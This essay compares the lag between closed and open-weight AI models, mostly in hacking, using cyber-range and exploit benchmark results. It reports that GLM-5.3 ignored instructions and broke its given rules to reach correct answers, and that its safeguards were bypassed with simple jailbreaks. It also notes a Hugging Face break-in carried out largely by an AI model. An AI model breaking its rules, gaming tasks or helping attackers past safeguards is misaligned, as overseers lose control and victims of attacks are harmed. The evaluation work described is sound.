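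Fully open models, whose developers also publish the training data and code, are further behind. In March 2025 the non-profit institute Ai2 (2025) released Olmo 2 32B, which it described as the first fully open model to beat both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini was then eight months old, but it was a small, cheap model that scored about the same on Epoch's index as the original GPT-4, which was two years old. Open-weight models had caught up with GPT-4 after 14 months, so fully open ones were about ten months behind them. This estimate is rough because Ai2 and Epoch used different tests.

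Fully open developers have made progress since. Ai2 released Olmo 3-Think, its first fully open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, in November 2025. This was about ten months after DeepSeek released R1, although R1 is far larger.

The large fully open models still trail the leading open-weight models. *Apertus 1.5* (October 2026) reports that its 70-billion-parameter model beat EuroLLM-22B, which is also fully open, on nearly all tests, but trailed the strongest open-weight models in the comparison on most. Those included Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models less than half the size of the Apertus model. These smaller models are well below the leading open-weight models.

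Small fully open models can perform as well as small open-weight ones. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a fully open model that uses 2.8 billion of its 16 billion parameters for each token, and finds that it matches or beats open-weight models that use a similar number. Publishing the data and code therefore doesn't seem to make a model worse. Fully open projects probably trail mainly because they can't afford to train models as large as Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters.

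The first dangerous model anyone can download will therefore probably be open-weight but not fully open-source. A rule that covered only fully open-source models would not apply to it.

### When frontier ability reaches a home computer

The best open-weight models are too large to run on an ordinary computer, so most people who want to use one have to rent machines from a company, which then has their account and payment records. Someone who runs a model at home leaves no such records, so it matters how long frontier ability takes to fit on a home computer.

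In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open models small enough to fit on one high-end gaming graphics card trailed the frontier by six to 12 months. The card it considered, an Nvidia RTX 5090, cost under $2,500 and has 32 gigabytes of memory. If each parameter takes up about half a byte, the card can hold a model of about 40 billion parameters and still have room for the text the model is working on.

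The estimated lag depended heavily on the test. On three sets of exam-style questions and problems, the small models were 6.3 to 7.4 months behind the frontier. On LM Arena, where people vote for whichever of two models' answers they prefer, they were 12.4 months behind. Epoch warned that developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular tests, so the lag in real use may be longer.

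Epoch also assumed that the model would handle about 8,000 tokens at a time. A reasoning model can easily write 20,000 tokens before it finishes an answer, which more than doubles the memory needed for the text. On Epoch's figures, that would leave room for a model of only about 25 billion parameters. An agent that works for hours on a computer network may need even more memory for its text.

Ahmad Osman gave a more recent and slower forecast in a talk published by AI Engineer (2026). He predicted that a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027, and he called this conservative. CAISI placed GLM-5.2 level with a closed model from December 2025. By that comparison, the closed model's abilities took about six months to reach anyone willing to rent a server. If Osman is right, they will take about two years to reach anyone with a good gaming computer.

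## How far open-weight models trail in dangerous abilities

The lag on general tests is only a rough guide to L(T), the lag at a particular danger threshold. In 2026, several groups measured the lag in hacking ability, and most estimates fall between four and seven months. There is much less evidence on biology, and nobody has published an estimate of the lag for automated AI research.

### AISI's tasks and cyber ranges

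The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023, and the best model has always been a closed one. The four-to-seven-month estimate that Semafor reported comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI used two kinds of test.

The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each requiring one skill, such as cryptography or finding a flaw in a program. Of these, 18 suit a technical person who knows little about security, 25 suit someone with one to three years of experience, 19 suit someone with three to ten, and eight need an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task.

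The second kind was the cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model must attack from start to finish. AISI gave detailed results for a range called The Last Ones, a corporate network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model tried it ten times.

| Open-weight model | Closed models with similar results on the 70 tasks | Closed models with similar results on the range |
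|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5, five months older | none given; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, seven months older |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, four months older | Claude Opus 4.5, just under seven months older |

The lag varies by task, so the headline estimate is not a margin of error. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven months behind on a long attack. DeepSeek V4 Pro was more than seven months behind on the range, because Sonnet 4.5 was itself behind the frontier when it came out.

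Which lag matters more depends on the attacker. An amateur needs a model that can carry out the whole attack, so the longer lag is the better guide. A skilled criminal can take over when the model gets stuck, so the shorter lag is probably more relevant. AISI puts more weight on the short tasks, partly because it has many more short tasks than ranges. The range scores also don't show whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

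A model that reaches step 16 of 32 has done less than half the work. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the later steps need more specialist knowledge and longer sequences of actions.

AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 found lags of six to ten months, so the gap seems to have narrowed. But the 2026 open-weight models had caught up only with closed models from before April, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever seen. AISI said it could not predict from its result whether open-weight developers would achieve the same jumps.

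The open-weight models are cheaper to run. A full-length attempt at the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so someone could run DeepSeek's model 71 times for the price of one Opus attempt. The extra attempts help if failures are mostly bad luck, but not much if the model gets stuck at the same step every time.

Two other groups reached similar figures using different methods. CAISI combined the results of several hacking tests and judged GLM-5.2 level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. It had placed the same model about six months behind in overall ability. On that evidence, open-weight models can trail by less in a dangerous ability than they do overall.

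The other estimate comes from a study that Jack Clark summarised in issue 452 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. The researchers measured how long hacking tasks take human professionals, then found the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. For the best models, that length was 3.2 hours. GLM-5, an earlier open-weight model from Z.ai, was 5.7 months behind the closed frontier.

### Kimi K3 and finished exploits

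Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, and the British and American institutes tested it together before its weights were public. They ran fewer tests than usual because of how the model was hosted. The main one was ExploitBench, a public test made at Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code on web pages, along with the official fix for each. The model has to build the most powerful exploit it can, meaning a program that takes advantage of the flaw.

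ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, from making the browser crash to taking it over completely, so a model can score quite well without finishing an exploit. UK AISI / CAISI reported a score of 32% for Kimi K3, but the model did not achieve a complete takeover on any of the 41 flaws. The strongest closed models achieved one on an average of 20 flaws. Their average score was 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

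A difference of 20 to 0 is too large to be luck. Even with only a 7% chance of success on each flaw, Kimi K3 would have finished at least one exploit about 95% of the time.

Kimi K3's results on The Last Ones were less one-sided. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest closed models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven of theirs. UK AISI / CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small and weakly defended businesses on its own if it is given a foothold in the network and told to attack.

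### GLM-5.3's uneven lead

Three weeks after the institutes published those results, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios reported that Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals in Cybersecurity* (2026) gives Z.ai's own ExploitBench score for the model.

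| Model | Date | ExploitBench score | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed) | April 2026 | 57.2% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | April 2026 | 40.7% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | June 2026 | 21.4% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 32.2% | UK AISI / CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | August 2026 | 54.4% | Z.ai |

If Z.ai's score is comparable with the others, open-weight models passed GPT-5.5 in August, about four months after its release. They were still 2.8 points behind Mythos Preview, but that gap is too small to mean much when the testers differ. For example, GLM-5.2 scored 24% in the joint evaluation, 2.6 points more than CAISI had found on the same benchmark a few weeks earlier.

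Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that it could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could. In *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, Abdullahi (2026) described the two models as close. Anthropic and Z.ai agree about the model's ability despite their opposite commercial interests. Fasano and colleagues also cite a September assessment by CAISI that ranked GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

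Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and gave it only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. An open-weight model with similar skill at exploits was available less than five months later, assuming Z.ai kept to its two-week delay.

Yet GLM-5.3 is further behind on a broader measure, Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on the index but only matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before August is January or February, well before Mythos Preview.

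On CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, slightly above the 83.8% that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had scored in June. That put it about two months behind on CyberGym, compared with perhaps five on building exploits and six or seven on Epoch AI's index. Z.ai had trained it heavily on one kind of work, and it did best on tests of that work. Its abilities extend beyond tests, since Epoch also got it to turn published Firefox fixes into working exploits.

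Long attacks remained more difficult. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage scenarios. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded from an open-weight model, but it was still behind the leading closed models.

If a danger threshold depends on one skill, open-weight models can therefore reach it with a much shorter lag than they have in hacking as a whole. A developer can catch up in a particular skill by training for it, and finding software flaws is easy to train because a computer can check whether the model has succeeded.

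### Kimi K3.1 Pro against Mythos 5

By December, an open-weight model had also caught up with a closed model released after the April jump, this time on long attacks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, compared the two models on three new ranges with better defences than The Last Ones. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November.

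The first range, Doing Life, is a small corporate network that follows basic security guidance, such as running antivirus software on every machine. The model starts inside the network and must complete 23 steps. In the advanced version, the model starts outside with no passwords, and the machines have the latest updates. Zero Energy, the hardest range, has no planted route for an attacker, and security reviewers had found no way in. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results for all three.

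| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | completed 3 of 10 attempts; step 20 of 23 on average | completed 2 of 10; step 19 on average |
| Doing Life Advanced | completed 1 of 10 | completed none of 10; reached step 21 of 23 at best |
| Zero Energy | completed none of 12 | completed none of 12 |

Two newer closed models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had completed Zero Energy a week earlier, succeeding in every run they finished (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*).

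Faisal puts Kimi about four and a half months behind Mythos 5, so AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held". The lag is nearly five months if Kimi's release is dated to November 4, when people could first download the weights. It could be longer still, because L(T) starts with the first closed model to reach a level, and a model older than Mythos 5 might have done just as well on these ranges. If Mythos Preview could have, the lag would be about seven months.

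Open-weight models have not yet reached the level of ability that Zero Energy requires. OpenAI announced Astra in September, so by early December open-weight models were at least two months behind, and the full lag is not yet known. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's closed frontier during 2027. With a lag of four to seven months from September, they would match it between January and April.

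### What ten attempts can show

Kimi's three successes on Doing Life, against the other model's two, are no evidence that it is the better hacker. If the two models were equally good, Kimi would get more of the five successes half the time.

The result is only modest evidence that Mythos 5 and Kimi are equally good. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 7% to 65% with three successes in ten attempts, and 3% to 56% with two. If Mythos 5 were really twice as good, succeeding 40% of the time against Kimi's 20%, Kimi would still do at least as well in a ten-attempt test about 22% of the time. The average number of steps was also similar on both versions of the range, which makes such a large difference less likely, but AISI accepts that it cannot rule out a modest one.

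Ten attempts are better for establishing whether a model can do something at all. Kimi completed the advanced range once, which proves that it can. Repeated failure is weaker evidence, because a model that could complete Zero Energy one time in ten would still fail 12 times in a row about 28% of the time. But a model as reliable there as GPT-6 Astra would almost never fail 12 times in a row, so the gap between Kimi and OpenAI's best models is real.

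A low success rate may be enough for an attacker. Each successful Kimi run cost about $42. At a 30% success rate, nine attempts would have a 96% chance of at least one success, if they were independent and uninterrupted.

The ranges have no staff watching for intruders and no automatic system that removes them, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. On a defended network, one failed attempt could get a model locked out. The absence of defenders makes both models look more dangerous than they are. It may also distort the comparison, because one model could be much easier to detect than the other without scoring lower. Martin quotes the institute's warning that neither version of Doing Life "necessarily shows a model could compromise a well-defended network".

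### Reasons to think the lag is shorter, or longer

Testers may underestimate open-weight models. In July, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from them, and said its set-up probably understated their ability slightly. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with the safeguards Z.ai trained into it still in place, though an attacker could remove them. Users can also retrain an open-weight model or build better tools around it, so it may become more capable after it is tested at release.

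The measured gap also depends on which models are tested. According to *Red Lines* (2026), at least seven Chinese developers publish the weights of highly capable systems. AISI's July analysis covered models from two of them. AISI chose the models most likely to be in the lead, but it could have missed a less famous model with unusual training like GLM-5.3's.

However, measuring the lag from release dates leaves out the time when only the company has the model, and OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the hacking in the Hugging Face incident.

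The lag is also shorter for ordinary criminals than in these tests, because they can't switch off a closed model's filters as testers do. AISI ran Mythos 5 without its usual safeguards, while Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks in the form Moonshot offered it. For anyone Anthropic would have blocked from using Mythos 5 this way, Kimi may be the first useful model at this level.

GLM-5.2 appeared more careful. CAISI sent it 30 openly malicious requests, and it refused most of them, even with a jailbreak. Jailbreaks also often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks that CAISI gave it with no stated malicious purpose. Deciding when to refuse such tasks is difficult because defenders build exploits too, and closed models' refusals had stopped Hugging Face's own investigators. GLM-5.3's safeguards were easier to bypass. Fasano and colleagues got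 past them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that did not work on Anthropic's protected models.

### Biology

OpenAI has made the most thorough attempt to find out how dangerous an open-weight model could become in biology. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. They trained away its refusals, trained it further on tasks related to creating biological threats, and let it search the web. They did the same for hacking, using practice problems from security competitions.

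The retrained model still did worse in both subjects than o3, a closed model OpenAI released in April 2025. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", its danger threshold, in both. On most of the biology tests, other open-weight models already came close to the retrained gpt-oss without similar retraining. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not add much to what people could already download.

gpt-oss still did not match o3 in biology nearly four months after o3's release, even with OpenAI's own staff working to improve gpt-oss. In July 2025, OpenAI began treating another closed model, ChatGPT agent, as having reached the "High" threshold in biology. So closed models probably crossed that threshold first, and gpt-oss had not crossed it by August.

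That is weak evidence about late 2026, because today's open-weight models are far more capable than gpt-oss and no developer of a leading one has published a similar study since.

The 2026 evidence is mostly about whether models comply with dangerous requests. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 a private set of sensitive biological questions. The model answered fewer of them than other Chinese models, but many more than American ones, and in more detail. CAISI graded compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a confident wrong answer would count as a safeguard failure even though it might mislead someone planning a poisoning.

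The closest thing to a measurement of the gap in biological ability is SaferAI's judgement that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology tests. This is one evaluation by a non-profit, so it is weaker evidence than the series of hacking tests. Neither AISI nor CAISI has published a lag in months for biology, and AISI warned readers not to infer one from its work on hacking.

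CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well overall as GPT-5, which OpenAI had treated as "High" in biology from its release in August 2025. If biological ability roughly keeps pace with general ability, this suggests that an open-weight model had crossed the "High" threshold by April 2026. Open-weight models also appear close to the frontier in textbook science. On FrontierScience, which includes olympiad problems in biology and chemistry, CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 73.5% and GLM-5.2 74.5%, against 79% for GPT-5.5.

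The inference has two weak points. First, CAISI's overall score is based on hacking, programming, science questions and mathematics, none of which tests whether a model can help somebody fix a failing experiment. Second, OpenAI's decision about GPT-5 was a precaution. The company could not rule out that the model would help a novice cause severe harm, but had not found that it would.

A proper comparison would give the same practical problems to a closed model and an open-weight one, with both models' refusals removed. An even better one would compare what novices achieve with each model and with neither. Such trials are expensive, and so slow that a stronger open-weight model may well be out by the time one finishes. Still, people fear an irreversible release most in biology, and a government that has measured the lag in hacking twice in six months could afford to measure it once in biology.

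### Automated AI research

There is even less evidence on how far open-weight models trail in automating AI research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have thresholds for models that could automate or greatly speed up this research, but nobody has published a comparison of closed and open-weight models against any of them. OpenAI checked that gpt-oss as released was below its threshold. For biology and hacking, OpenAI also retrained the model to find out how much better it could become, but it did not do this for AI research.

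Programming tests are a relevant but poor substitute for tests of AI research ability. Mythos Preview scored 80.1% on PortBench, CAISI's private programming test, nearly twice GLM-5.2's 41.7%, although GLM-5.2 was two months newer. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 43.8%. If AI research were mainly writing large programs, open-weight models would have been well behind in mid-2026. But researchers also have to choose promising experiments and notice when a result is wrong, which PortBench doesn't measure.

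The point at which open-weight models reach a dangerous level of ability may also matter less for AI research than for hacking. A criminal can do a lot of harm with a hacking model on a rented server, but someone who downloads an automated researcher still needs thousands of chips for its experiments, and most of those who have that many are companies that already build frontier models. For AI research, the point at which closed models reach that level matters more, because a company can use its model to help develop the next one before anyone outside knows the model exists.

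Open-weight models don't seem to be better behaved than closed ones, which is a separate question from how capable they are. In tests separate from its attack scenarios, Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a model that broke the rules it had been given to get the right result, much as OpenAI's agents did in July. The conditions differed, so this evidence can't fairly compare closed and open-weight models. It does suggest that few incidents with open-weight models are reported partly because few people are looking for them.

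### Thresholds that companies have declared

The companies' own announcements provide a last check on the forecast. Under their safety policies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each said that a model had reached a danger threshold, had reached the alarm point below one, or was close enough to a threshold that they could not rule out its having reached it. The table lists some of the main cases, along with the first open-weight model known to have matched each closed model on comparable tests.

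| Threshold | Closed model and date | What the company decided | First open-weight match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | could not rule it out | not measured |
| OpenAI: biology and chemistry, "High" | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | treated as reached, as a precaution | not measured |
| Google DeepMind: help with the same kinds of weapons | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | alarm point reached | not measured |
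| Google DeepMind: hacking | Gemini 2.5 Pro, by June 2025 | alarm point reached | not measured |
| Anthropic: automated AI research | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | applied the stricter safety standard without deciding | not measured |
| OpenAI: hacking, "High" | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | treated as reached, as a precaution | GLM-5.2, June 2026, on AISI's 70 short tasks |
| Anthropic: no formal threshold, but general release withheld over hacking | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | access for selected defenders only | GLM-5.3, August 2026, nearly level at building exploits |
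| OpenAI: hacking, "Critical" | Astra, September 2026 | reached | none by early December 2026 |

Open-weight models may have reached a level of ability even where this has not been measured. For instance, they have almost certainly overtaken Gemini 2.5 Pro at hacking, because they have since matched much stronger models. But the date they overtook it is unknown, so nobody can calculate the lag.

The matches are also less exact than they look. OpenAI never assessed GLM-5.2 against its own definition of "High", so the table includes the model because it did about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex on short tasks in another organization's tests. On the long range, GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6, a closed model of the same age as GPT-5.3-Codex, only as far as step 11. By a stricter standard, the first match might be Kimi K3 in July or GLM-5.3 in August, which would make the lag five or six months instead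 of four.

In every measured case, the closed model came first. The forecast is right about the order for hacking, and probably for biology, where the closed companies were taking precautions in mid-2025 and gpt-oss still trailed o3. It is more doubtful that closed models came "well before" open ones. Two of the four hacking levels in the table had an open-weight match, or a near match, within about six months. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start, but by late August anyone with enough rented hardware could run a model nearly as good at building exploits.

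## Whether the gap will last

In hacking, open-weight models have recently taken about four to seven months to match closed ones. For the next dangerous ability, the lag could be much longer or almost zero. It depends on how much the leading companies outspend their followers, how easily others can copy them, and who decides to publish a model. Any of these could change quickly.

### Why the biggest spenders get there first

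Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how AI abilities can spread widely while the leaders stay ahead. A developer that spends i dollars on training gets f_h(i) computing operations from its chips, and its training methods turn those operations into a model with performance

p = f_a(f_h(i)).

As chips get cheaper and methods get better, more developers can afford any given level of performance (the access effect), and every developer, including the richest, gets a better model for the same money (the performance effect).

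Suppose a model with some dangerous ability would cost $900 million to train today, and that the cost falls to a third every year. A company that spends $300 million on each model gets the ability in one year. A company that spends $33 million gets it in three years, and a university group with $400,000 gets it in about seven. But by the third year, the first company's $300 million buys a model that would cost $8.1 billion today.

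Pilz and colleagues found that costs fell roughly threefold a year in older examples. Training an image classifier to a fixed accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. In 2022 the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the 2020 price.

If the leader spends R times as much as the follower, and the computing and methods available to each improve by a factor of g a year, the lag in years is

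L = ln R / ln g.

In the example, R is 9 and g is 3, so the firm trails the company by two years. Real budgets also grow. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later, so OpenAI's spending nearly tripled each year. If everyone's budget triples annually, g rises from 3 to 9, and a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget trails by about 13 months.

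So if the spending ratio stays constant, the lag does too, however large the budgets become. Doubling the ratio adds less than four months to the lag. This may help explain why the American companies' vastly greater resources have not opened a wider gap, which puzzled Lambert (2026) in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*.

But 13 months is still about twice the lag that most tests measured in 2026. Followers probably save money by copying the leaders. If copying makes each dollar c times as effective, the lag becomes ln(R/c) / ln g. The numbers below are only illustrative.

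| Situation | Lag |
|---|---|
| Leader spends 10 times as much; copying is worth a factor of 3.3 | 6 months |
| The same, but leader spends 20 times as much | 10 months |
| The same as the first row, but copying stops helping | 13 months |
| The same as the first row, but everyone's progress slows from ninefold to threefold a year | 12 months |
| The same as the first row, but copying is worth a factor of 10 | none |

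The model assumes that extra computing keeps making AI more useful. But performance on some tasks has a ceiling. For example, programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s. When leaders reach a ceiling, they stop improving and followers catch up. A leader would still be the first to cross any danger threshold below the ceiling, but it might later have no better AI to defend against the followers.

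### Money and chips

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese open-weight developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). OpenAI spent even more. Epoch AI guessed that the overall gap in computing power hadn't changed much over time, which would fit a fairly steady lag.

The gap may grow over the next few years because American companies are building data centres that each cost tens of billions of dollars, while export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening".

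Chinese developers can get around the controls by smuggling chips or renting them through cloud services. In July 2026 a White House official accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips to build Kimi K3, although Nvidia's boss disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House*). If the accusation is true, stricter enforcement could lengthen the lag. In the illustration above, halving the followers' computing power would add about four months to the lag.

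A developer can sometimes catch up without a bigger model, though. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more computing used for post-training, the stage in which a model already trained on a huge body of text is trained further on particular kinds of work. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, and that K3.1 Pro solved 81% three months later.

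The strongest reason to expect a growing gap is that AI could speed up AI research. The company with the most chips can run the most copies of the best model as researchers. The leaders would then progress faster than everyone else, and the lag would keep growing even if the spending ratio stayed the same. This is why open models fall so far behind in Kokotajlo's scenario. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the speedup so far was perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years.

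### Copying methods

OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design and training in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Secrecy slows followers down, but ideas still spread when researchers change jobs or talk to friends at other companies. Just knowing that something is possible also helps followers. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Other developers copied OpenAI's reasoning models about as quickly, some using several times less computing power.

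Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold difference in computing power. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the leader kept improving. Working out the method also takes time. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could simply copy what the leaders had found.

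The leaders can copy too, and open developers make it easy. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that Moonshot published a technical report and some of its software along with K3's weights. Moonshot claims K3's design gets 2.5 times more intelligence from each unit of computing. If that is right, OpenAI and Anthropic can use the same ideas on many more chips.

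Still, sharing helps open developers keep up with one another. Chinese companies build on each other's published work, and Lambert thinks this makes China the most likely place for a discovery that changes who wins.

### Distillation and what it leaves out

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, lets a follower copy some of that model's abilities without knowing how the developer produced them. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

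MiniMax alone may have collected 100 billion tokens, by Epoch AI's estimate, far more than the about four billion needed to distil DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller model. Epoch AI's best guess is that distillation lets a follower reach broadly similar ability with several times less computing, though not ten times less. The savings can be far larger for a narrow skill. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, one result on a mathematics test would otherwise have taken "multiple orders of magnitude" more computing, possibly hundreds of times more.

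Very small distilled models lose much of the larger model's ability. R1 scored 79.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Lambert also expects distillation to matter less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error instead of from a teacher's answers.

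In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US president, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. Researchers replied that there was no evidence for such claims, according to *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026).

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation would explain why K3 came close to the frontier on general tests but fell far behind on ExploitBench. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few good examples of hacking. The British and American institutes tested the American models with these filters off, so they measured abilities that Moonshot could hardly have copied.

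Neither institute concluded that missing answers held K3 back, and the later results count against the idea. K3.1 Pro made its large gain in exploiting flaws even though Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from its training. GLM-5.3 became good at exploits after Z.ai let it practise finding flaws. K3 may have been weak at hacking because Moonshot hadn't yet trained it much on related skills. If missing answers did hold K3 back, then filters on closed models also hold back open-weight ones in the most dangerous subjects, but the delay to Moonshot was only about three months.

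### Who publishes, and how soon

The lag also depends on whether companies are willing to release open models, and they often change their minds. In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg wrote an essay called "Open Source AI is the ...". Meta later considered dropping a planned open-weight model for a closed one, and by April 2026 it reportedly planned to offer open versions of its next models "eventually". Baidu switched from closed to open with ERNIE 4.5, after DeepSeek's success with R1.

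In April, Epoch AI saw signs that Alibaba was moving towards closed releases. But in July, three days after Kimi K3's launch, Alibaba previewed a 2.4-trillion-parameter model and promised to publish its weights, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*.

If the best open developer stopped publishing its models, the lag would grow only by that developer's lead over the next best, so losing one company makes little difference while others are close behind. The Chinese government could widen the lag more, because it could stop most of the leading open developers at once. By Raschka's figures, someone who had to use Amazon's Ergo instead of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early December would have been nearly three months further behind the frontier.

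Some developers now sell access to a model for a short time before they publish it.

| Model | Service launched | Weights published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | July 16 | July 27 | 11 days |
| GLM-5.3 | August 14 | August 28 | 14 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 23 | November 4 | 12 days |

The dates for Kimi K3 come from the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) and Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed that Moonshot published K3.1 Pro by November 4, as promised.

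Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for safety reasons, because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Two weeks is small compared with a six-month lag, but every extra week of delay adds a full week to the lag. A three-month delay would lengthen it nearly as much as doubling the leaders' budgets would in the illustration, provided that no rival published a similar model in the meantime.

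Moonshot tried to make the published K3.1 Pro less dangerous by cutting hacking material from its training. The published model solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's exploit test, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material, so the cuts roughly doubled the failure rate. But Constantin also reports that, by Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, so anyone who wanted more hacking ability could download that model instead.

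Theft could eliminate the lag. Pilz and colleagues warn that competitors, states or major terrorist groups may try to steal the weights of a leading model. A spy agency would probably keep its copy secret, so the public lag would stay the same while one dangerous attacker had a frontier model. A thief who posted the weights online would immediately make the model open-weight. No case of either had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025.

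### Models that stay inside the company

Measured lags leave out the time H between a closed model reaching an ability and its release, so

true lag = measured lag + H.

GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Open-weight models matched it on Epoch AI's index about 14 months after its release, so they were about 21 months behind OpenAI, counting from the end of training.

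There is much less evidence for 2026. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, it took 114 days to release Fable to the public. They assumed the February date, so the figure is rough. On the same assumption, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview's skill at exploits more than six months after Anthropic finished training that model, but less than five months after Anthropic announced it. Adding 114 days to a measured lag of six months would make it nearly ten months.

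A company may also never release a model, as with the OpenAI research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. Outsiders still can't tell when that model first became capable of such a break-in.

Competition pushes companies to release models sooner. OpenAI and Anthropic together released a model every 51 days on average in the current era of AI agents, down from every 120 days in the previous era. At the current pace, two other models would come out while a company held one for four months. But safety concerns push companies to hold models back, as when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders.

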